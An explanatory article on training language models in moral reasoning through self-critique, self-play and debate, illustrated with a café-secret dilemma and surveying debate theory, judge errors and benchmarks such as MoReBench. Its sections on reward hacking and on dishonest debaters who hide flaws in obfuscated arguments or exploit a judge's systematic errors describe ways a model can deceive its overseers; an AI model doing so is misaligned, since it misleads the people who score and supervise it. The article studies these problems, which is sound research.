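# Training language models to reason about ethics through self-critique, self-play and debate

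## Self-critique, self-play and debate as ways to train moral reasoning

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn by predicting text that people wrote. Developers then train them further, partly on text the models produce themselves when they criticize their own answers, interact with copies of themselves, or debate in front of a judge. Much of this work concerns safety, mathematics and computer code, but researchers have also tried these methods on ethics. They hope to improve a model's moral reasoning, meaning its ability to pick out the morally relevant facts of a case, see what those facts count for or against, weigh them, and reach a recommendation that fits the weighing. It is an open question whether the training improves this ability or only makes the model's arguments more convincing.

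### One dilemma, three methods

Suppose your friend Martin makes you promise to keep a secret, then tells you that his café will be bankrupt within weeks. Another friend, Ruth, later mentions that she is about to put her savings into the café. If you keep your promise, she will probably lose the money. Do you tell her?

A model's first answer might be that you should keep your promise and that Ruth's investments are her own affair. In self-critique, researchers then prompt the same model to find what is wrong with that answer. It writes that the answer ignores how much Ruth stands to lose and treats silence and disclosure as the only options. They then prompt it to rewrite the answer. The new version advises you to go back to Martin, give him until Friday to tell Ruth himself, and warn her if he doesn't. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic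 used this loop to make a chatbot less harmful. In their example, the model first names an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then criticises its reply as an invasion of privacy, and finally advises against breaking in.

In self-play, a model acts against or together with copies of itself. One copy might speak for Martin and another for Ruth, and they look for terms that both could accept. Martin's copy asks for a week of silence so that he can talk to his bank. Ruth's copy refuses unless her money stays where it is in the meantime, and they agree on no payment until she has seen the accounts. The method became known through board games such as chess and Go, where a program can play itself repeatedly and the rules decide who won. *Search Self-play* (2025) describes self-play with language models as one model taking the different roles, with the rules of the game turning the outcomes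 into a training signal.

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, or one attacks the other's answer, and a judge decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it as a training method in *AI safety via debate*. In their version, both debaters see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the game is zero-sum. In the café case, the first debater says that you should tell Ruth, because her savings will be gone for good while Martin will only be embarrassed. The second replies that you can protect her without breaking your word, by urging her to have an accountant read the books before she signs. The first answers that Martin keeps the books, and the latest set he could show her is a year old. The judge must decide whether this answer defeats the second debater's point. Such a debate follows a single line of argument and leaves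 most considerations unmentioned. Irving et al. intended this, because if both sides always choose their best reply, one short path can stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments.

These methods overlap. The two debaters are often copies of one model, so training by debate is frequently training by self-play as well.

Researchers usually measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and nobody replies. In the café example, the judge would hear only the case for telling Ruth. Studies differ in how they choose the answer the consultant defends. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the consultant defends an answer it produced itself. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) instead assigned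 the consultant a side, which was correct half of the time. A consultant that has to defend answers it would not have given is a weak baseline, which can make debate look good even if the opponent contributes little.

"Multi-agent debate" often refers to a group discussion in which no model has to defend a side and no judge weighs the arguments. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes a procedure in which several models answer a question independently, read one another's answers, revise their own, and after some rounds take a majority vote. For example, five copies of a model might start three to two for telling Ruth and finish four to one. To avoid confusion, the word "debate" on its own is better kept for the kind with a judge.

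### From text to training

None of these exchanges changes a model by itself. A chatbot can criticise and rewrite its answer without its weights, the numbers that determine which words it produces, changing at all. In training, something also selects or scores the text, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of text more likely.

In the simplest version, Bai and colleagues kept only the final revision, paired it with the original question, and trained the model to give that answer straight away, without the draft or the criticism. A model trained this way on the café example would learn to begin with the advice to go back to Martin.

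Reinforcement learning uses a score instead. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, set out the standard picture. The model in training is the policy. At each step it sees the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or a piece of one. A finished answer earns a number, the reward. The policy writes many answers, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In symbols, if the policy π answers question x with text y and earns reward r(x, y), training looks for the weights that maximise

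E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E is the average over the policy's own answers. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π₀, and β sets its size. Without the penalty a policy can slide into gibberish that happens to score well.

An automatic checker can supply the reward r for a sum or a piece of code. For most other tasks, developers have relied on people's preferences, usually through a second model trained to predict them. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model or the policy itself scores the answers. Bai and colleagues wrote roughly ten principles in plain English and had a model use them to choose the less harmful of two answers. They then trained a further model on these choices and used its scores as the reward.

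A judge can also supply the reward directly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sampled a judge model's decision eight times for each exchange and used each side's share of the votes as its reward. If the proposer of an answer gets six of the eight votes, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The same policy is trained in both roles, while the judge stays fixed.

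Training then depends on the judge, and judges make systematic mistakes. Suppose the judge of the café dilemma slightly favours answers that mention Kant. Some of the policy's answers will mention him by chance, those will score a little higher, and training will make them more common. Eventually every reply about a friend's secret mentions Kant, and the reward has risen although the advice about Ruth is no better. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward by exploiting errors in how it is given, without doing the intended task better. Kenton and colleagues list flattery, bragging and misleading the user among its familiar forms, since judges tend to overrate all of them.

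### Better arguments or better-sounding ones

Using debate to improve moral judgment rests on the premise that a model that argues well is more likely to judge well, so rewarding good arguments should improve its judgments. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) set out to test this premise in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. Aristotle expressed a similar idea in the first book of the *Rhetoric*, where he held that true and just things naturally tend to prevail over their opposites, and that when judges decide wrongly, the speakers are to blame.

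The idea has some merit, because to argue well for telling Ruth, a model has to notice that her loss would be permanent, address the promise, and have an answer about the accountant, as a person thinking the matter through would. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to expose whatever the first speaker left out. "AI Safety via Debate" (Irving et al., 2018) rests its formal case on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

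But training can only reward arguments that the judge thinks are sound. De Kuthy Meurers et al. raise the rival possibility that optimisation selects for how arguments are phrased. A firmer tone or a vivid line about Ruth's years of saving could win more votes without the model identifying any new consideration or weighing any differently. Aristotle saw part of this difficulty when he granted, in the same passage, that even exact knowledge does not easily convince some audiences. A single training run may well improve both reasoning and persuasive phrasing, so experiments are needed to measure the relative size of the two effects.

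An experiment needs to keep four things apart, because any of them can improve without the others.

The verdict is the model's answer, either to tell Ruth or to keep quiet. A silly reason, such as Ruth's name coming last in the story, can lead a model to a verdict you would endorse.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) divide the reasoning that leads to a moral verdict into finding the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, saying why they matter, combining them into a judgment, and noticing what further information is needed. In the café case, a good reasoner would ask whether Ruth has already seen the accounts. They compare the usual tests of moral verdicts to a mathematics test that rewards predicting what people answer. A system could get a perfect score on such a test by repeating common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes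 numbers smaller. The philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities respond to the same concern in a paper in *Nature*. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they want evaluations to show how and why a model responds as it does before anyone relies on one for tasks such as allocating organs for transplant.

Consistency means giving the same verdict when only irrelevant details change. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, put each question to a model in several wordings and with the two options in either order. If the model picks "tell Ruth" when that option is listed first but "keep quiet" when "tell Ruth" is listed second, this is a presentation flip. Consistency is easy to measure, but it isn't enough to show good moral reasoning, because a model that always sided with keeping a promise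 would never flip, whatever was at stake.

Persuasiveness is how often an argument moves a judge or reader to its side, whether or not that side is right. A model that could win the café debate from either side would be very persuasive, but its arguments would not help you decide what to do.

### Why ethics is a hard case

Self-play works best when an external check can determine who was right. According to *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), this is why most self-play work on language models has focused on code and mathematics. A judgment about the café case can't be checked by running a program or looking up the answer.

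The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Dilemmas* defines a genuine dilemma as a situation in which you ought to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither obligation overrides the other. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since lost his mind. He ought to return it, but the duty to prevent harm clearly overrides that obligation, so most people see a conflict but not a genuine dilemma. The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that some duties, such as keeping promises and preventing harm, can't be ranked once and for all, because the harm is sometimes slight and the promise important. The café case also depends on the details. If Ruth were lending Martin twenty pounds, most people would keep quiet. If Martin has time to tell her himself, you may have no dilemma, but if she signs tomorrow and he refuses to tell her, you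 have one again.

Philosophers also disagree about whether genuine moral dilemmas exist. Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that a good moral theory leaves no room for them. If such dilemmas exist, some questions have no single right verdict for a developer to reward, and even if they don't, there is no agreed way to check which verdict is right. *MoReBench* (2025), a collection of test dilemmas, grades the reasoning instead, because several conclusions may be defensible.

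The lack of an answer key also makes reward hacking harder to detect. On mathematics problems, researchers can see when the reward rises while the share of correct answers falls, and choose a version of the model from before accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues point out that this is hard to do for questions of value and trade-off, where there is no accuracy to measure.

Some moral questions, though, have answers that nearly everyone accepts, such as whether a driver should slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate into him. Scherrer and colleagues collected hundreds of these questions, keeping only those on which at least two of three annotators found one action clearly preferable. Such judgments give researchers a standard of correctness that is fixed independently of the argument. Researchers can use them to identify a model whose moral judgment is badly wrong, but they are less useful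 for telling good judgment from mediocre, since easy cases require little weighing.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the premise, and each has limits. Theory can identify the conditions under which honest argument should win, but not whether real models and judges meet them. Tests of moral reasoning measure a model at a single point in time, and their accuracy depends on their questions and graders. Training experiments on moral questions come closest to direct evidence, because researchers can compare the same model before and after training. Debate training on questions with known answers can reveal whether the model is fooling its judge, though researchers can only guess whether results from a subject like algebra carry over to moral questions. Experiments in which models debate without further training show how a debate immediately affects a verdict, but not what a model would learn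 from training on many debates. Studies of persuasion measure how much AI-written arguments change people's views, but on moral questions they rarely establish whether those views improved. Experiments on judges test whether the person or model assigning the reward can tell a sound argument from a persuasive one, and most of them have to use questions with known answers.

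## Theoretical arguments for and against debate as a guide to moral truth

Irving and colleagues wanted to use debate to teach AI systems human goals when people can't judge the systems' answers without help. Each agent chooses which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one. In their example, Alice and Bob advise you on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that your passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't rebut this, she loses. She would also lose if she switched to Hawaii, because Bali has already beaten Alaska.

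The debate proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, both agents should do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat this assumption as something to test by experiment, but they also offer a mathematical reason for optimism.

### What a weak judge could decide

To see how much a limited judge could get out of the game, Irving and colleagues replace the person with a computer program H, which reads a statement and outputs "true" or "false". H has to be fast. Its running time may grow only as a fixed power of the length of its input, which computer scientists call polynomial time. On its own, H can answer the questions in a class called P. If one agent may hand it a piece of evidence x, it can also answer questions in the class NP, such as whether a large sudoku has a solution, since a completed grid is hard to find but easy to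 check. With an opponent who replies y, the question becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

or "is there an x that survives every possible reply y?" Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question q, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

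Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1000, when there are 168. She must also say how many are below 500. If she gives the true figure, 95, she is claiming that there are 75 in the upper half, where there are only 73, so Bob challenges that half. She then has to split it in the same way. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For the primes below a 300-digit number, about a thousand rounds would be enough, though no computer could count those primes one by one. A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), analyses how few bits of a debate the judge has to inspect.

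The theorem makes the strong assumptions that both agents play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that H never misjudges the final statement. Some of what the agents reveal must also be impossible to fake. For example, two agents can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin. For the theorem to help with training, the learning algorithm must also find nearly perfect play and stay there. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both agents become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again. Kovařík and Carey's *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) offers a formal framework for asking when debate rewards the truth.

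In Irving and colleagues' one experiment, an honest agent and a liar took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge program, which saw six pixels in all. The liar could pick misleading pixels but couldn't forge any, so the experiment met the condition about fakery by design. The judge recognised 59.4 per cent of the digits from random pixels. With debate, it recognised 88.9 per cent when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4 per cent when the liar could change its claim along the way. In the café case from the previous section, a debater could reveal Ruth's bank balance just as it could reveal a pixel, but there is nothing to uncover that would settle whether her loss outweighs your promise to Martin.

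Debate faces a more basic difficulty in ethics, because the theorem starts from a problem with a right answer and picks a judge H to suit it, whereas people with a moral question have to start from whatever judge they have. Perfect play then reveals what follows from that judge's standards, across far more arguments than the judge could survey, and this is the moral truth only if the standards are good. For example, if the judge of the café case gives no weight to harm that comes from staying silent, better debaters will find more convincing arguments for staying silent.

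### What its authors say about values

Irving and colleagues concede that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs in photographs and still doubt it for complex moral questions. They ask whether argument can move people away from moral sentiments that are wrong. Part of the problem is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether you already believe its conclusion. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other's refutation may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

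They also worry that a single line of argument is a poor way to weigh several considerations. They suggest that one debater summarise how the considerations add up and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works if the considerations can simply be added together, but Irving and colleagues aren't sure that it works otherwise. Moral considerations often can't be combined that way. Martin's embarrassment matters if his café is merely struggling, but hardly at all if he is defrauding Ruth. A debate that focuses only on his embarrassment could miss that difference.

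Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. If a biased judge changes course when a debater exposes the bias, the debates may end up unbiased, but if the judge welcomes statements that reinforce an ethical bias, the debates could end up more biased than the judge was at the start. They suspect that debate helps above some threshold of ability and does harm below it, though they call this only an intuition and don't know which side of the threshold people are on.

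They also propose a way to test moral debate without knowing all the right answers. In a well-known study, employers called back applicants with white-sounding names more often than applicants with otherwise identical résumés and African American-sounding names. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. Researchers could therefore check whether a few steps of debate make judges less likely to discriminate.

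### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which causes a problem even with a perfect judge. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates they ran between people, partly on physics questions. They found several dishonest tricks and changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the new rules let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater who made the statement. But they found no fix for arguments with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

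In the obfuscated-arguments problem, a dishonest debater makes a long argument containing a mistake that the honest debater can't locate. For example, a fast test can show that a large product of two primes isn't prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and says that each interval contains none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims must be false but can't tell which, and a challenge picked at random will almost always land on a true one. The dishonest debater can then say that the honest side's proof must also contain a mistake somewhere. Either way, the judge sees a long argument in which nearly every step holds up.

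The trick is fairly easy in ordinary language. The debater picks a claim that is likely to be true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the claim is true and supports the answer. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has collected enough false premises to defend almost anything. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust only conclusions that the honest debater has the computing power to verify. This is a severe restriction, because experts often know things that they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step. An experienced nurse may rightly sense that a patient isn't consenting freely but be unable to explain why.

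Moral philosophy has arguments that resemble this, although nobody designed them to deceive. In the 1980s Derek Parfit described one that starts with a population of very happy people. Adding more people whose lives are worth living seems to make things no worse. Sharing welfare equally, at a slightly higher average, then seems to make things better. Repeating these steps enough times leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, and implies that this population is better than the original one. Most people reject this conclusion, but philosophers still disagree about which step fails. With the large number, a separate test proves that there is an error. The main evidence of an error in Parfit's argument is that its conclusion seems wrong, and some philosophers accept that conclusion.

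In one response, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed a version of debate that does not use zooming in and in which an honest debater with limited computing power can win. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen (2024) points out that an argument in this form can be far too long to produce even when the model's own reasoning is short.

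*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still narrows the debate to smaller and smaller claims, but changes the opponent's task. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each is to be true, instead of finding the false one. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims, says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim up in turn. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimates. Alice gains only if she correctly predicted the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more the larger the error is.

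Suppose one of Alice's five smaller claims is false and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 20 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where his estimate is off by 20 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again one level down, his error shrinks to about 4 points, leaving her little to win. Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice to make these estimates, provided she splits each claim into few parts.

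This makes it harder for honest provers to win, since Bob can also cast doubt on a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win only for stable arguments. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ · ε, where ρ is a modest number. They give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support, where ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If an argument fails whenever any one of its steps fails, ρ equals the number of steps, so a thirty-step proof is much more fragile.

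Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover in this game can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels, if she has a stable argument and can answer every smaller claim in it. They also prove that a suitable estimator can limit any prover's expected payoff to that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error η. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the honest prover is guaranteed only 1/256. The error η must be smaller than that, and the computation Bob needs grows as 1/η². The July 2026 version of their paper corrects the original main theorem, which defined stability incorrectly.

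They think stability is a natural requirement when human judgments are fuzzy, and this seems right for much of ethics. If many separate considerations favour telling Ruth, being wrong about one of them rarely matters. But moral permissions often have many exceptions. Keeping a secret may be fine unless somebody gets hurt, the person lied to obtain the promise, you have a special duty to the victim, and so on. An argument that none of thirty exceptions applies has a ρ of 30 even if it is entirely correct. Unless there is a more stable argument for the same verdict, an honest prover can gain very little under the protocol.

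### Errors in the judge

Prover-estimator debate still treats the human judgment in the last round as the truth. Suppose a judge gets 99 out of 100 simple claims right. If nobody can predict the mistakes, a dishonest debater can do little to exploit them. But if the judge always misjudges very small risks, the debater can steer every debate towards a claim about such a risk, and the judge may then pick the wrong winner nearly every time.

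Voudouris, Witte and Akata develop this worry in a 2026 paper on what they call judge hacking. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the paper shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. The judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide, and its accuracy on the worst claims a debater can reach matters more. Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) had already identified such errors as a weakness of debate and proposed partial remedies. Kenton and colleagues, who have trained models through debate, expect judge hacking unless the rules restrict the debaters. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges sided in 121 of 196 trials with the debater who used a biased argument.

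Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest that diverse juries could help. The idea goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell also mention. If eleven judges decide independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. But a jury can also do worse than a single judge, since the majority's accuracy falls to about 25 per cent if each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time. Independence matters just as much, because eleven people with the same blind spot will fall for the same argument. Carro and colleagues found that majority votes among copies of one model preserved the error that most of them shared. To mislead a diverse jury, a debater has to find a single argument that exploits several different weaknesses.

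In ethics, it is less clear what a mixed jury would cancel out. If two jurors disagree about whether a number is prime, one has made a mistake, but if they disagree about Ruth, one may care more about promises and the other more about consequences. The vote may then depend mainly on how many jurors of each kind there are. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists biased judgment and contested values as separate obstacles to human supervision, but a jury's verdict doesn't show which of them affected it. Jurors can also share a moral error that none of them notices. A jury of ancient Athenian citizens could have been quite diverse in age, wealth and trade and still have found nothing wrong with slavery.

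### What a moral debate could track

Whether debate can lead to moral truth depends partly on what moral truth is. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, like claims about the distance to the moon. If they are right, debate could help as long as people's moral intuitions are at least weakly sensitive to the moral facts, because debaters could use the judge's better intuitions to expose the worse ones. But nobody can measure how reliable these intuitions are, because that would require independent access to the moral facts.

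Some people hope to use debate to make models truthful and then ask a truthful model what the right thing to do is. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael rejects this as replacing a modest claim he could defend with a much bolder one. A model could truthfully report everything it knows about Martin's accounts and Ruth's savings and still not know whether you should break your promise. Irving and Askell take no position on whether anything is objectively good, but they point out that even if something is, developers can't currently use it as a training target.

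They aim at something closer to what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which you compare your moral principles with your judgments about particular cases and revise either one until they fit together. Perhaps you believe that people should always keep their promises, but also that you should warn your neighbours about a gas leak even if you promised your landlord not to mention it. You might then limit your principle so that a promise can't oblige you to let other people come to serious harm. Then you apply the new principle to Ruth's case and see whether you can accept the result.

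Debate looks well suited to finding such conflicts, because each debater gains by showing that the other's answer clashes with something the judge believes more firmly. It is less clear that debate would always lead to the same conclusion. Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same reflective equilibrium. If the judge could resolve a conflict in two ways, the winner may be the debater who chooses which conflict comes up first. As a partial check, Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the opinion keeps shifting towards the last speaker, the debate hasn't settled the question.

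Irving and Askell use "reflective equilibrium" in a more demanding sense, to mean the answer a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time and no biases. They doubt that this is well defined for real people, and they expect some moral disagreements to remain even under those conditions. When people disagree in this way, they want an AI system to recognise it and either choose an action that is reasonable on both views or wait. Giving Martin until Friday to tell Ruth himself may be such an action. But waiting isn't always neutral, since Ruth might sign tomorrow without knowing what Martin has to tell her.

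If there are no moral facts and no stable equilibrium for debate to reach, debate could still uncover ordinary facts, such as the state of someone's accounts, and show the judge where two of their own opinions conflict. It might also favour sincerity, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this effect. But once the facts were established and the contradictions resolved, winning would only mean that the debater had persuaded this particular judge.

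### A slick argument and a sound one

A small invented example, meant only as an illustration, shows what a rebuttal has to achieve. Suppose that a judge scores each argument by

score = soundness + w × rhetoric,

where w is the weight the judge gives to style. A sound but dull argument for telling Ruth has soundness 2 and rhetoric 0. A slick argument for keeping quiet has soundness 0 and rhetoric 3. It declares that a promise is a promise, and that anyone who would break one was never a friend. With w = 0.8, the sound argument scores 2 and the slick one scores 2.4. If nobody replies, training will reward the slick one.

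Now the other debater points out that Martin had no right to ask for a silence that could ruin somebody else. If this lowers the slick argument's score by 0.5 points, to 1.9, the sound argument wins. Any drop of more than 0.4 would be enough. With a judge whose w = 1, the slick argument would start at 3, and the rebuttal would have to lower its score by more than one point.

The slick debater can reply too. If it takes 0.5 points off the sound argument, perhaps by calling it cold and calculating, the slick argument wins again, 1.9 to 1.5. For the sound argument to win, objections have to lower the slick argument's score by at least 0.4 points more than they lower the sound one's. In this example, that is what the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie means.

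If the dispute were about arithmetic, the points the slick argument lost to a rebuttal would depend mostly on whether the judge could follow the correction. In the café case, they also depend on what the judge thinks about promises. A judge who already believes that promises lose their force when they endanger a third party might take off 0.9 points. A judge who thinks that promises bind you regardless might understand the rebuttal perfectly and take off only 0.1, leaving the slick argument ahead by 2.3 to 2. The second judge would probably also dispute the argument's soundness score of 0. Other rebuttals don't depend on the judge's moral views. If the slick argument had said that Ruth could get her money back at any time, both judges could see from the contract that this was false.

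### Whether reasons change moral judgments

How much a good objection reduces the appeal of a bad moral argument depends partly on human psychology, and there is some reason for pessimism. In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in "The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail" that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people then look for reasons to support them, as a lawyer does for a client. He drew on interviews about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception. Many people called this wrong because of the risk of birth defects or emotional damage. When the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out, they often kept their verdict and admitted that they couldn't explain it. If most judges are like this, a rebuttal can refute every reason a judge gives without changing the verdict.

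Edward Royzman and colleagues questioned this reading in 2015. Many of their participants didn't believe that the siblings would come to no harm, so they still had a reason for their verdict, and few people remained who had none. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene had found in 2012 that a strong argument for tolerating the siblings' behaviour moved people more than a weak one, but only when they had to think for a couple of minutes before answering. Haidt himself thought that people rarely reason their way out of an intuition on their own, but that other people's arguments can prompt a new one. This supports debate more than self-critique, though it doesn't establish whether the new intuition will be better than the old.

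Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber are more optimistic about argument. In 2011 they proposed that human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and judging their arguments. This would explain why people are biased and lazy when they produce arguments but fairly demanding when they assess someone else's. In a 2016 study, Mercier and colleagues showed people their own earlier arguments as if another participant had written them. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own arguments, and they were more likely to do so when the arguments were invalid. Groups also do much better than individuals on some logic puzzles. In one, roughly one person in ten finds the answer alone, compared with about three quarters of small groups.

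If Mercier and Sperber are right that people evaluate other people's arguments better than their own, debate divides the work sensibly, because each side can be one-sided while somebody else evaluates. But people might evaluate moral arguments less well than solutions to logic puzzles. Everyone in a group recognises the answer to a logic puzzle once a member explains it, which often doesn't happen with a moral question. A group that already agrees can also talk itself into a more extreme version of its view.

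Studies of professional philosophers give little reason to think that training makes people better judges. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral cases in different orders. One pair came from the trolley problem, in which you can save five people from a runaway trolley either by diverting it towards one person or by pushing someone into its path. The order affected the philosophers' judgments at least as much as other people's, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a second study, published in 2015, the order had no less effect on philosophers who were encouraged to pause and consider other versions of the case, or on those who claimed expertise on the issue. A debater who chooses which case to mention first could exploit this, even with an expert judge.

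Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood have replied that an order effect needn't be irrational, since people may learn something from the first case that bears on the second. That could explain why the first case changes how people see the next one, but it explains less well why people who have seen both cases end up endorsing different principles. Trolley cases are also hard by design, so the effect may be weaker where people hold firmer views.

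Moral arguments can change what people do. In 2020 Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published an experiment in which some university students discussed the ethics of eating meat and others discussed charitable giving. Among those who discussed meat, the share of campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while it didn't change in the other group. The purchase records can't show whether the students' moral judgment improved, because that depends on whether eating meat is wrong.

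## How moral reasoning in language models is tested

Tests of language models face the same problem as the students' purchase records, since a change in verdicts need not be an improvement.

The first large benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, avoided this problem by treating most people's verdict as the right one. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, which has more than 130,000 short examples. In one part, a model reads about something a person did and predicts whether people would call it clearly wrong. For the café case, the text might be "I let my friend put her savings into a café that I knew was going bankrupt." The model gets a point if its answer matches the human label. This was a sensible place to start, since models at the time often failed even on obvious cases. But a model gets the same point if it has only learned that the word "bankrupt" tends to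 appear in stories about wrongdoing.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared the answers with some reference standard. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, and none checked whether the reasons a model gave had led to its verdict. Nearly every test also used stories in which someone had already picked out the relevant facts. *Beyond Verdicts* compares this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model. In real life, a relevant fact, such as the news about Martin's café, might be one remark in a long conversation about other things.

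### Grading the reasoning with a rubric

*MoReBench*, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, grades a model's reasoning against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for what a good answer should contain or avoid. In 59 per cent of its 1,000 scenarios, a person wants advice, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend made to show they care. In the others, an AI system has to decide for itself, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three people with a background in moral philosophy wrote the criteria, at least 20 for each scenario and 23,018 in total, and a second expert reviewed each rubric.

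About 39 per cent of the criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations, and 24 per cent concern how the answer combines them. The rest ask whether the reasoning is clear and the advice useful and harmless. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for a critical fault, to +3, for a critically important point. An automated judge, the language model GPT-oss-120b, decides whether an answer meets each one. A perfect answer gets 100, and an answer that commits every fault and makes none of the good points gets 0. In other words, the score is the share of the total weight, ignoring minus signs, that an answer earns by making the good points and avoiding the faults. (The formula printed in the paper doesn't quite produce this scale, so the example below follows the description in words.)

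Suppose a model gives this advice about Ruth: "She could lose savings that she can't replace. Give Martin until Friday to tell her. If he doesn't, warn her yourself, but say you heard it from one of his suppliers." An invented rubric with four criteria would grade it as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer do this? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that Ruth's loss could be permanent | +3 | Yes | 3 of 3 |
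| Explains why her loss does or doesn't outweigh the promise | +3 | No | 0 of 3 |
| Suggests letting Martin tell her first | +2 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Advises lying to Ruth | −2 | Yes | 0 of 2 |

The answer earns 5 of 10 points, so it scores 50. Without the lie about the supplier, it would score 70. If it also said that Ruth's loss outweighs the promise because Martin had no right to a silence that could ruin her, it would score 100. One sentence is enough to earn those last 30 points, but the judge can't tell from it whether the model weighed anything before writing it. Under the third criterion, an answer that told you to make Ruth get an accountant's opinion before she signs would lose two points, though it might protect her just as well.

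Chiu and colleagues tested whether their rubrics favour one verdict. Experts wrote good essays arguing for opposite conclusions on 30 of the cases, and the two groups of essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, which is not a significant difference. The judge's results are less reassuring, with an F1 score (agreement with the experts, from 0 to 100) of about 76 in its worst category. GPT-5 scored only 77 and cost about eighty times as much to run.

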